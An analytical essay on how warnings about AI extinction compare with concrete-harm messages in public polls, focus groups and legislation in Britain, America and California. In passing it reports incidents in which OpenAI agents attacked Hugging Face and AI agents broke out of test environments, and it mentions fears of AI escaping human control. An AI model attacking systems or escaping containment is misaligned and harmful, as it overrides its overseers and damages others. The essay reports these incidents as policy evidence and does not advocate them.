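*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The messages covered six themes, with three on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

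The poll used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), which forces people to make trade-offs. Each respondent saw four of the messages, selected at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times.

With 1,063 respondents, 15 questions each make 15,945 sets of four, or 63,780 slots for a message. Shared among 18 messages, that comes to about 3,540 appearances for each. The simplest way to score a message is:

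score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ appearances

If everyone picked at random, each message would be picked as best about 886 times and as worst about 886 times, so it would score zero. A message picked as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times would score (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,543, or 0.17. Researchers often fit a statistical model instead of counting, but the idea is the same.

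MaxDiff scores show only how a message does against the others on the list, not how persuasive it is in absolute terms. Because every set produces exactly one winner and one loser, the scores always add up to zero across the 18 messages. Some messages must therefore score below zero even if all 18 are very persuasive, and the top-scoring message may still be unpersuasive.

Among the themes, jobs scored highest, children also did well, and existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk performed worst across all demographics, but in the detailed results it ranked worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

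The winning theme is largely speculative too, so its success isn't a clear victory for documented harm over speculation. Most people who worry about AI and jobs haven't lost a job to AI but are making a forecast. In a June 2026 Pew survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports. With both jobs and children, people can picture the danger reaching their own household, which is different from its having already happened to somebody.

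Not every message about catastrophe did badly. Those about weapons of mass destruction got a modest response and did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A terrorist with an engineered virus might kill as many people as a rogue AI, but the public already knows what terrorists and viruses are. In a later poll consistent with this, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Advocates who want to talk about catastrophe might do better to start with misuse, if it is among the dangers that worry them.

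Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. A single message, about an AI therapist who left a user unsure what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the rhetorical tactic. This makes it less likely that existential risk scored badly only because of clumsy wording, but better-written messages might have scored higher.

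### Why extinction may be a hard sell

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers to extinction warnings. First, people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of it makes them defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may catch their attention and then make them dismiss the argument. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario of rapidly accelerating AI progress feels unrealistic. Third, people engage better with information they can connect to themselves, a tendency known as the self-reference effect. Parents can imagine losing a child more easily than an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

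These explanations are plausible, but the paper didn't test them and acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that the barriers operate in the case of AI. The evidence for terror management theory is also weaker than the paper implies. *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) repeated a classic experiment on the theory in 21 laboratories and found that thinking about death did little to make people defend their worldview.

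Nuclear war complicates this argument, because it is among the deadliest subjects and has inspired some of the largest protests in history. According to the paper, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, did affect public opinion and policy. The paper attributes this to the fact that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, so the danger didn't feel abstract. If so, the main obstacle for warnings about AI is the lack of a precedent, which one sufficiently alarming incident could provide.

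The paper's other evidence comes from Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" were always few, and peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence statement about extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when they jumped amid news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT.

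A documented harm seems to have achieved in a week what the warnings hadn't in two years, but a death wasn't enough by itself. Earlier suicides had led to peaks in searches for "AI suicide" in April 2023 and October 2024 without any comparable interest in regulation. Google also scales each chart to its highest point, so a huge news story makes everything else on it look flat, and someone who searches for a subject may only be curious. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves call search data volatile and a limited proxy for salience.

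### Message tests in 2026

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, planned in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, to measure actions such as signing a petition as well as intentions. In the resulting randomised, preregistered trial, from March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. On Social Change Lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The index is presumably relative, since the top score is exactly 100, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of those who read about extinction were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

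Extinction warnings have therefore come last in two countries and under two different methods, which is much stronger evidence than either test alone. The results differ on what should replace them. Jobs won in America but scored little more than half as much as the environment in Britain, and the American test didn't include an environmental theme, which might have beaten jobs. News also affects responses. Anger about child safety surged in the British participants' written answers during the week when the chatbot Grok was in the headlines for producing fake nudes of real people.

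Engagious, an American research firm, found a way to make warnings of AI catastrophe more believable, partly by luck. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to register their reactions to a script. In July, they heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

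The full story of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face came out before the August round. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. The script that worked began with familiar problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described the Hugging Face attack, and finally turned to future catastrophe and the rules that might prevent it.

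This roughly fits the example of nuclear war, since the attack supplied a precedent. But focus groups are small, and Engagious didn't assign the two scripts at random. It also made other changes between the rounds, such as admitting that the subject sounded like science fiction, so the attack may not fully explain the result. The July groups had also supported all six proposed rules, including a "kill switch" and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Advocates may therefore not need to convince people that AI could kill everyone to get them to agree to rules. Doing so might still affect how strongly people feel, and AI policy usually lacks strongly felt support.

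Engagious calls the attack a real-world example of actual harm. Hugging Face was certainly a victim, but the story seems to have frightened people mainly because of what it revealed about AI agents. The message worked even though the attack is closer to a demonstration of capability than to a harm like a teenager's death.

Concrete messages also help people who want the public to like AI. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) ran a randomised test on 2,004 British adults and found that a modest promise of shorter waiting times and better front-line care in the health service was more persuasive than dramatic visions of a transformed society. Abstract claims about the future may be unpersuasive whether they promise great benefits or warn of extinction.

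### What the public believes about extinction

Many Americans believe AI could wipe out humanity, even though extinction makes a poor slogan. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% thought this at least somewhat likely, though 70% said the same of nuclear weapons. YouGov asked 1,770 adults a similar question for Yahoo News in October 2025, and 53% considered it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). By the end of September 2026, after public warnings from AI company staff, 73% of adults in a Quinnipiac University poll were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

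The figures of 44%, 53% and 73% can't be read as a rising trend because the questions differ too much. People can be concerned about something they think is improbable. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. Only 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, about half the figure that YouGov had obtained the previous autumn. Far fewer people think of AI when pollsters don't bring it up. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century. About 9% named AI, against 58% for climate change.

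The same problem probably explains why concern about losing control of AI appeared to fall from 67% to 36% in two years, a statistic that advocates have used to argue that extinction warnings are backfiring. The statistic is usually attributed to the Seismic Foundation, the nonprofit where Trippenbach and Scala work. The foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in America and Europe, but only in June 2025. One survey can't show a fall, so the 67% must come from another poll. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey, alongside a 2023 British government one, as evidence that concern was "holding steady" at around 60%.

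The two descriptions can't both be right, and the fall is less believable because a change of wording can easily produce a 31-point gap. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, a survey from the same summer, 85% of Americans were concerned about the loss of human oversight. That figure isn't good evidence that concern more than doubled in a few weeks.

Repeated polls by the same pollster are more useful, and they show a partisan split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. In another YouGov poll that month, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns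 are rising quickly*, 2026).

The July focus groups suggest that one reason for the partisan split is that conservatives are less impressed by warnings from technology executives. Democrats may also be reacting to a Republican president who resisted regulation. The split hurts advocates because a cause backed by only one party stalls whenever the other is in power.

The polls also make the theory of mortality avoidance look doubtful. If reminders of death made people reject the warning, majorities wouldn't keep agreeing with it. They seem to agree without making AI a priority. In the poll that Jain reported, 6% of voters listed AI as one of their top two issues, while 25% thought AI would probably wipe out humanity but left it off that list. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI off. Perhaps they didn't believe it, or they believed it and saw nothing they could do.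 Advocates would need different messages for those two groups, but the polls don't distinguish between them.

### From survey answers to legislation

Stated willingness to act is a poor guide to action, so a message that wins every online comparison may still bring nobody to a town hall. Trippenbach and colleagues saw a sign of this in their focus groups. Jobs was their best theme, but participants rarely connected their own job to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

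The paper comes from staff at organisations with a stake in the answer: Seismic, which exists to raise public concern about AI; the campaign agency Blue State; and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They say extinction warnings moved them to act, so the low score they report for existential risk may not be what they hoped to find. Their stake is more likely to have biased the next step in their argument, that public mobilisation will produce good laws.

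That step depends on what they call spillover. Anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for developers, all of which would also help prevent catastrophe. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into environmental policy. But they concede that a campaign might stall at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without building any capacity to regulate frontier models. None of the message tests provides evidence on whether a campaign would spill over or stall.

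Neither Trippenbach and colleagues nor Hoes and Gilardi tested legislators, who, unlike survey respondents, have staff to read reports, hear from lobbyists who dispute those reports, and can be voted out. Teneo surveyed 102 British MPs but ran its randomised test on the general public. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff did test politicians in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), working with an AI think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators. Stories about AI engaged the legislators about as well as expert information. But the experiment didn't compare extinction with documented harms, and clicking on a link doesn't show that a legislator would vote for a bill.

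A message that fails to persuade the public might still persuade a politician who has an hour to hear the argument and ask questions. For instance, the campaign group ControlAI talked directly to British parliamentarians about extinction and got more than a hundred of them to back its position publicly.

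## The 2023 extinction warnings and what became of them in Britain and America

Two public warnings in the spring of 2023 brought the idea that AI might kill everyone into mainstream politics. In an open letter published on 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI company to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI.

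Besides extinction, the signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs. They wanted new regulators, watermarks on AI-generated material and legal liability for harm. No company paused. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, along with Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement included no specific policy, so it was easy to sign for people who disagreed about what to do, but governments could also endorse it without doing anything.

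### What the warnings changed in 2023

Britain's government was already working on AI when the pause letter came out. Earlier in March, ministers had announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, and in April they gave it £100 million. Part of its original job was to help Britain build and adopt such models. In a policy paper on 29 March, the government left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. ChatGPT's success is enough to explain these decisions.

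By the autumn the taskforce's job had changed to testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and according to the official account they discussed risks including existential threats. In June Sunak announced an international summit on AI safety and put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently written in the *Financial Times* about slowing the race to "God-like AI". Hogarth hired researchers to do the testing. In October Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence in a speech, but added that Britain would not rush to regulate. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November.

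Without the warnings, Britain would probably still have had an AI taskforce, but not one that studied whether models could escape human control. The warnings also suited Sunak, who wanted a subject on which Britain could lead the world after leaving the European Union.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, though no law required them to. More than a hundred trade unions, charities and campaigners complained that the summit had shut out the people AI was already affecting, the outcome O'Shaughnessy had feared.

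President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests, but the order did not restrict what companies could build or release. The threshold was about five times the usual estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4, so the rule covered no model then on the market.

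Much of the rest of the order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights. These parts drew on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House had published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. People who feared catastrophe had more influence on the reporting rule. Politico reported that December that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had helped to write the order, and that the rule closely resembled what RAND's staff had recommended. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Bruce Reed, an aide to Biden, told the Associated Press that the president also became more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI.

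Other governments' responses give some idea of what ChatGPT would have prompted by itself. Italy's privacy regulator blocked the chatbot for about a month in the spring of 2023 because of how it handled personal data. China introduced rules for generative AI that August, largely to control what chatbots could say. Neither country needed an extinction warning to do this, so Britain and America would probably have acted on AI in 2023 anyway, most likely on privacy, disinformation or bias. The advocates seem to have changed what the British and American governments focused on, getting them to look for dangers in models more powerful than any then in use.

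This refutes part of the strong claim about documented harm, because the warnings brought government action as well as attention. Nobody had died in an AI catastrophe when Sunak founded the institute or Biden required the reports. But neither leader stopped a company from doing anything, so it remains unclear whether a warning can produce a binding limit.

### The reversal

Enthusiasm in Congress for regulating AI was fading before Donald Trump returned to office. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. By 2024, when POLITICO published *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, Lieu was co-chairing the House AI Task Force and no longer thought fear was a good enough reason to legislate. He wanted to know "the threat or the harm" a law was supposed to stop before he backed it.

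Lieu's remark strongly supports strategists who favour concrete messages, but he asked for a threat *or* a harm, so a specific account of how a model might cause a disaster could have satisfied him. Lobbying probably mattered as well. The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, said that more lawmakers were openly questioning whether advanced models were really so dangerous, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies.

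Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's order, and did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later governments met in Paris for the successor to Bletchley's AI Safety Summit, which the French hosts had named the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told them that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. America and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. The British government complained that the declaration was vague about global governance and said too little about national security.

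On 14 February, three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which many people took as a surrender to Washington. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It continued to study whether humans could lose control of AI, so the change hurt the AI ethics camp more than it hurt those who feared extinction.

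| Result of 2023 | Step on the scale of influence | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit and declaration | 1. Attention | More summits followed, with less emphasis on safety |
| British AI Safety Institute | 2. A new institution | It survived under a new name |
| American AI Safety Institute, set up alongside Biden's order | 2. A new institution | It survived, but in June 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
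| Biden's reporting rule | Roughly 3, though companies reported to the government rather than the public | Trump repealed it after less than 15 months |

The highest-ranking result was also the easiest to undo, because it depended on one president's signature and Congress never turned the reporting rule into law. Britain's institute had no basis in law either, but its staff had skills that a government worried about cyberattacks would want whether or not it believed the extinction warnings. The institute also placed very little burden on AI companies, so they had no reason to campaign against it.

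### The low point after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after Sam Altman compared it to a PhD-level expert in every subject. It set records on some tests but had technical bugs, and many users thought it worse than its predecessor in everyday use. OpenAI also angered them by withdrawing all its older models without warning, a decision it soon reversed.

Officials in the Trump administration took the disappointment as proof that the advocates had been wrong. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong".

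That December the journalist Garrison Lovely published interviews in *MIT Technology Review* with 20 people who studied or campaigned for AI safety, including prominent advocates. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that they remained as committed as ever, which isn't surprising, since Lovely had chosen people who had staked their careers on the subject. Their answers are more useful as a record of the gains they thought they still had. They pointed to the European Union's AI Act, California's new law on frontier models and interest in AGI among some members of Congress, though they worried that all of these had become vulnerable.

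The two laws were harder to undo than Biden's order, because a legislature would have to vote to repeal them. The advocates had also kept their most respected supporters. Hinton, who had won a Nobel Prize in 2024, told Lovely that the biggest change in recent years was that people who were "hard to dismiss" now said AI was dangerous. He gave the example of Eric Schmidt, who used to think humans would simply switch off a dangerous AI.

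Their argument survived because it never depended on a particular date. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, pointed out that most experts had once expected AGI to take many decades and now expected it in anywhere from a few years to 20. She said it would be a huge deal even if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years. Most of the people Lovely interviewed had pushed their forecasts back slightly, and some, including the researcher Jeffrey Ladish, were relieved to have more time.

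Russell is right about the logic, but politicians don't seem to have understood the argument that way. They listened to the warnings in 2023 partly because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had astonished them. When a later product didn't astonish people, officials treated this as evidence against the danger, although a badly managed release is a poor guide to where the technology will be in five years. Sacks and Krishnan also declared the matter settled too soon. Within 15 months, AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts to earlier dates again.

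### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI began its British campaign in late 2024, just as Washington was losing interest. It is a nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and its backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Its staff talked about extinction, contrary to what message tests would have suggested. ControlAI describes its method as informing lawmakers about the risk "without mincing words".

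ControlAI's staff approached parliamentarians without an introduction. One policy adviser, García Martínez, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* having briefed more than 70 of them by mid-May 2025. Slightly over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Usually only two staff members gave the briefing. ControlAI also held eight meetings with parliamentary staff alone. García Martínez's later post, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports twice as many meetings.

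Members of the public added some pressure. ControlAI has a mailing list of over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and gives them tools for contacting lawmakers and journalists. Its British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

ControlAI says each success also made the next one easier. It started in Britain with no supporters, but in Canada, Germany and America it could open meetings by saying that dozens of British lawmakers already recognised the danger. This explanation is believable, although it comes from the organisation itself, because a politician who worries about looking foolish has less to fear from a cause that former ministers have joined. ControlAI also revised its pitch every week in response to how meetings had gone.

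*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* records that ControlAI had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, including 93 at Westminster, around 6% of the two Houses. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians. If most supporters signed after a briefing, the campaign persuaded a large share of the people it met, though those who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than their colleagues, and a politician gives up very little by signing a statement.

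ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is also milder than the briefings. It opens by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company bosses have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, a reference to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning from 2023. Signatories therefore agree that experts have given this warning, without personally predicting that AI will kill anyone. The statement then says that specialised AI benefits science and medicine, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on the government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

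Labour had made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto, so the statement's signatories were asking ministers to do something they had already said they would do. They did not ask for a ban on superintelligence. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, who both heard about extinction in private and signed a demand about security and regulation. This helps explain how the extinction message could win them over when it came last with the public.

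No law had followed by December 2026. When the number of supporters passed 100 in December 2025, the government held that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026. In March, 11 MPs from three parties proposed an amendment to a government bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in a catastrophic emergency. The Commons hadn't considered it when the forum post appeared in May. ControlAI also drafted a full bill with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office.

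The demands grew bolder that autumn. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Three days later, in a letter that ControlAI published, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had used a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law, and such bills very rarely pass without the government's help. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that members of Congress were also proposing a ban.

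Ben Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP and ControlAI supporter, then prepared to lead a Commons debate on regulating advanced AI, reportedly the first (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). He wanted binding rules on the most powerful systems and an international agreement to control them (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

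All of this counts as attention, the lowest step of the scale. It is still a lot for such a small team to win in two years, and ControlAI has since taken the same message abroad. It says its work led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, and that it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and their staff.

### Why Britain has no AI bill

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, refused to legislate, arguing at the Labour conference in the autumn of 2026 that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build it, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted by Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, thought Narayan was overstating the law.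 A developer who trains a model on copyrighted work without permission risks a lawsuit from the owners, but the law doesn't ban developing the model.

Advocates who relied on documented harms did no better than those who warned of extinction. On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single AI regulator in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee had heard evidence about sexual deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, and systems that flagged workers for disciplinary action without good reason.

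Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, had introduced the superintelligence bill six days earlier. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), he argued that no approach to AI anywhere in the world was fit for purpose. Within a week, he had asked for one law because of a possible catastrophe and another because of harm to identifiable people. The government turned down the ban, and on 20 November it answered the committee by stressing the role of existing regulators.

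This counts against the weak claim, at least for a general AI law. Ministers didn't want such a law, whether to protect economic growth, to keep good relations with Washington or to avoid writing rules that would soon be out of date. Their reluctance doesn't seem to have depended on the type of danger.

On 18 November, another parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, described the resulting gap in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs praised the AI Security Institute but noted that it is not a regulator, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and can't insist on testing a model before release. Nobody in Britain has a general power to stop the release of a dangerous model, and companies have no duty to report incidents. The MPs found ten such gaps. Like the senators who had held a hearing on rogue AI in September, they cited incidents in which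 AI agents had broken out of test environments.

### Burnham's call for human control

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people couldn't fully understand or be sure of controlling. He wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

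- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in Britain in November 2027. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

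The AI Security Institute had a lot to do with this. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and research director, Nate Burnikell, had written to Burnham the day before. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes them as saying that there are "no known methods" for ensuring a model always does what its developers want. They also told him how far the automation of AI research had gone. OpenAI put the value of its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. The 2023 warnings had helped give the institute its purpose. Three years later, its directors were warning the prime minister from inside the government, with evidence that nobody had in 2023.

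Burnham also had a documented harm in mind. Attackers had recently hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits, and he thought the speed and nature of the attack suggested that they had used AI tools. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reported that he told the MPs AI was at a "tipping point" and could start to do serious damage. The attack may explain some of the urgency but not the plan itself, because in September *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) had already described his hopes for a global agreement.

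The government responded quite differently to the two dangers. After the cyberattack, Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences. He also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and will fine those that neglect security. For loss of control, the government proposed international talks and created a Cabinet committee, which at most counts as a new institution. The comparison is imperfect because the cyber bill was already under way before the attack, but it fits the weak claim that documented harm gets firmer rules.

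Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham, when asked about an AI bill, indicated that common international principles should come first. A reasonable argument for this order is that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and British law can't control what they do at home. But Parliament could still set conditions on the models sold in Britain. By waiting for the G20, Burnham has made a British law depend partly on the United States, which refused to sign even the Paris declaration. He acknowledged that governments might need to start on safeguards before the 2027 summit, but he gave no date for a bill.

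## California's vetoed safety bill and the laws that followed it

In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have set binding limits on frontier AI models. The bill addressed disasters that hadn't happened, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The Assembly passed it by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, so most legislators were willing to act before there were any victims. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

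Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law by Scott Wiener, the San Francisco state senator who also wrote the vetoed bill. It covers much the same dangers but doesn't restrict what companies build or release. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, the same computing threshold as in Biden's reporting rule. It also covered models adapted through further training, if that training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million.

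The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included damage on that scale by an AI system acting with little supervision, if the same actions would be serious crimes when committed by a person. Harm didn't count if the model had only provided information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

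Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, publish a safety plan and be able to shut it down. The shutdown duty would have applied only to copies under the developer's control, not to copies others had downloaded. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked every year that the developer was complying. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train such a model.

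One clause of SB 1047 would have banned developers from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything except training and testing, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. This clause made the bill a binding limit, the fourth step on the scale of influence. The bill didn't define an unreasonable risk. A court would have considered, among other things, how a company's safety plan compared with those of its competitors.

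The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or put public safety in imminent danger, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. A court could also have awarded damages or ordered the developer to stop.

### The veto

The bill's sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence extinction warning. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

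OpenAI, Google, Meta, many investors and some academics opposed the bill. They worried especially about open models, which anyone can download and modify. The bill wouldn't have required developers to be able to shut down downloaded copies, but it would have required them to take reasonable care that modified versions weren't dangerous, which is hard once a model is public. According to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), the industry lobbied intensely because the bill would have become a de facto national standard. Eight Californian members of Congress also wrote to Newsom, calling the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical".

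Wiener replied that people were already trying to attack power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make this easier. "It's not science fiction at all," he told KQED. So he was already presenting the bill as a response to familiar threats rather than to extinction.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and for not being based on enough evidence about what AI systems could do. He contrasted it with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks"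 that he had signed the previous month.

That contrast supports the weak claim that documented harm makes legislation easier. But Newsom's main objection to the first bill, its size threshold, doesn't explain very well why he later signed SB 53. That law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, places most of its duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and likewise doesn't consider whether a model makes critical decisions.

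### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on frontier models. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group finished in June, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Developers would disclose how they manage risks, and outsiders could check their claims. The report took no position on any particular bill.

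Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January. In July he expanded it to include the group's ideas on transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have encouraged him to go ahead. A governor would find it awkward to veto a bill that included his own experts' recommendations.

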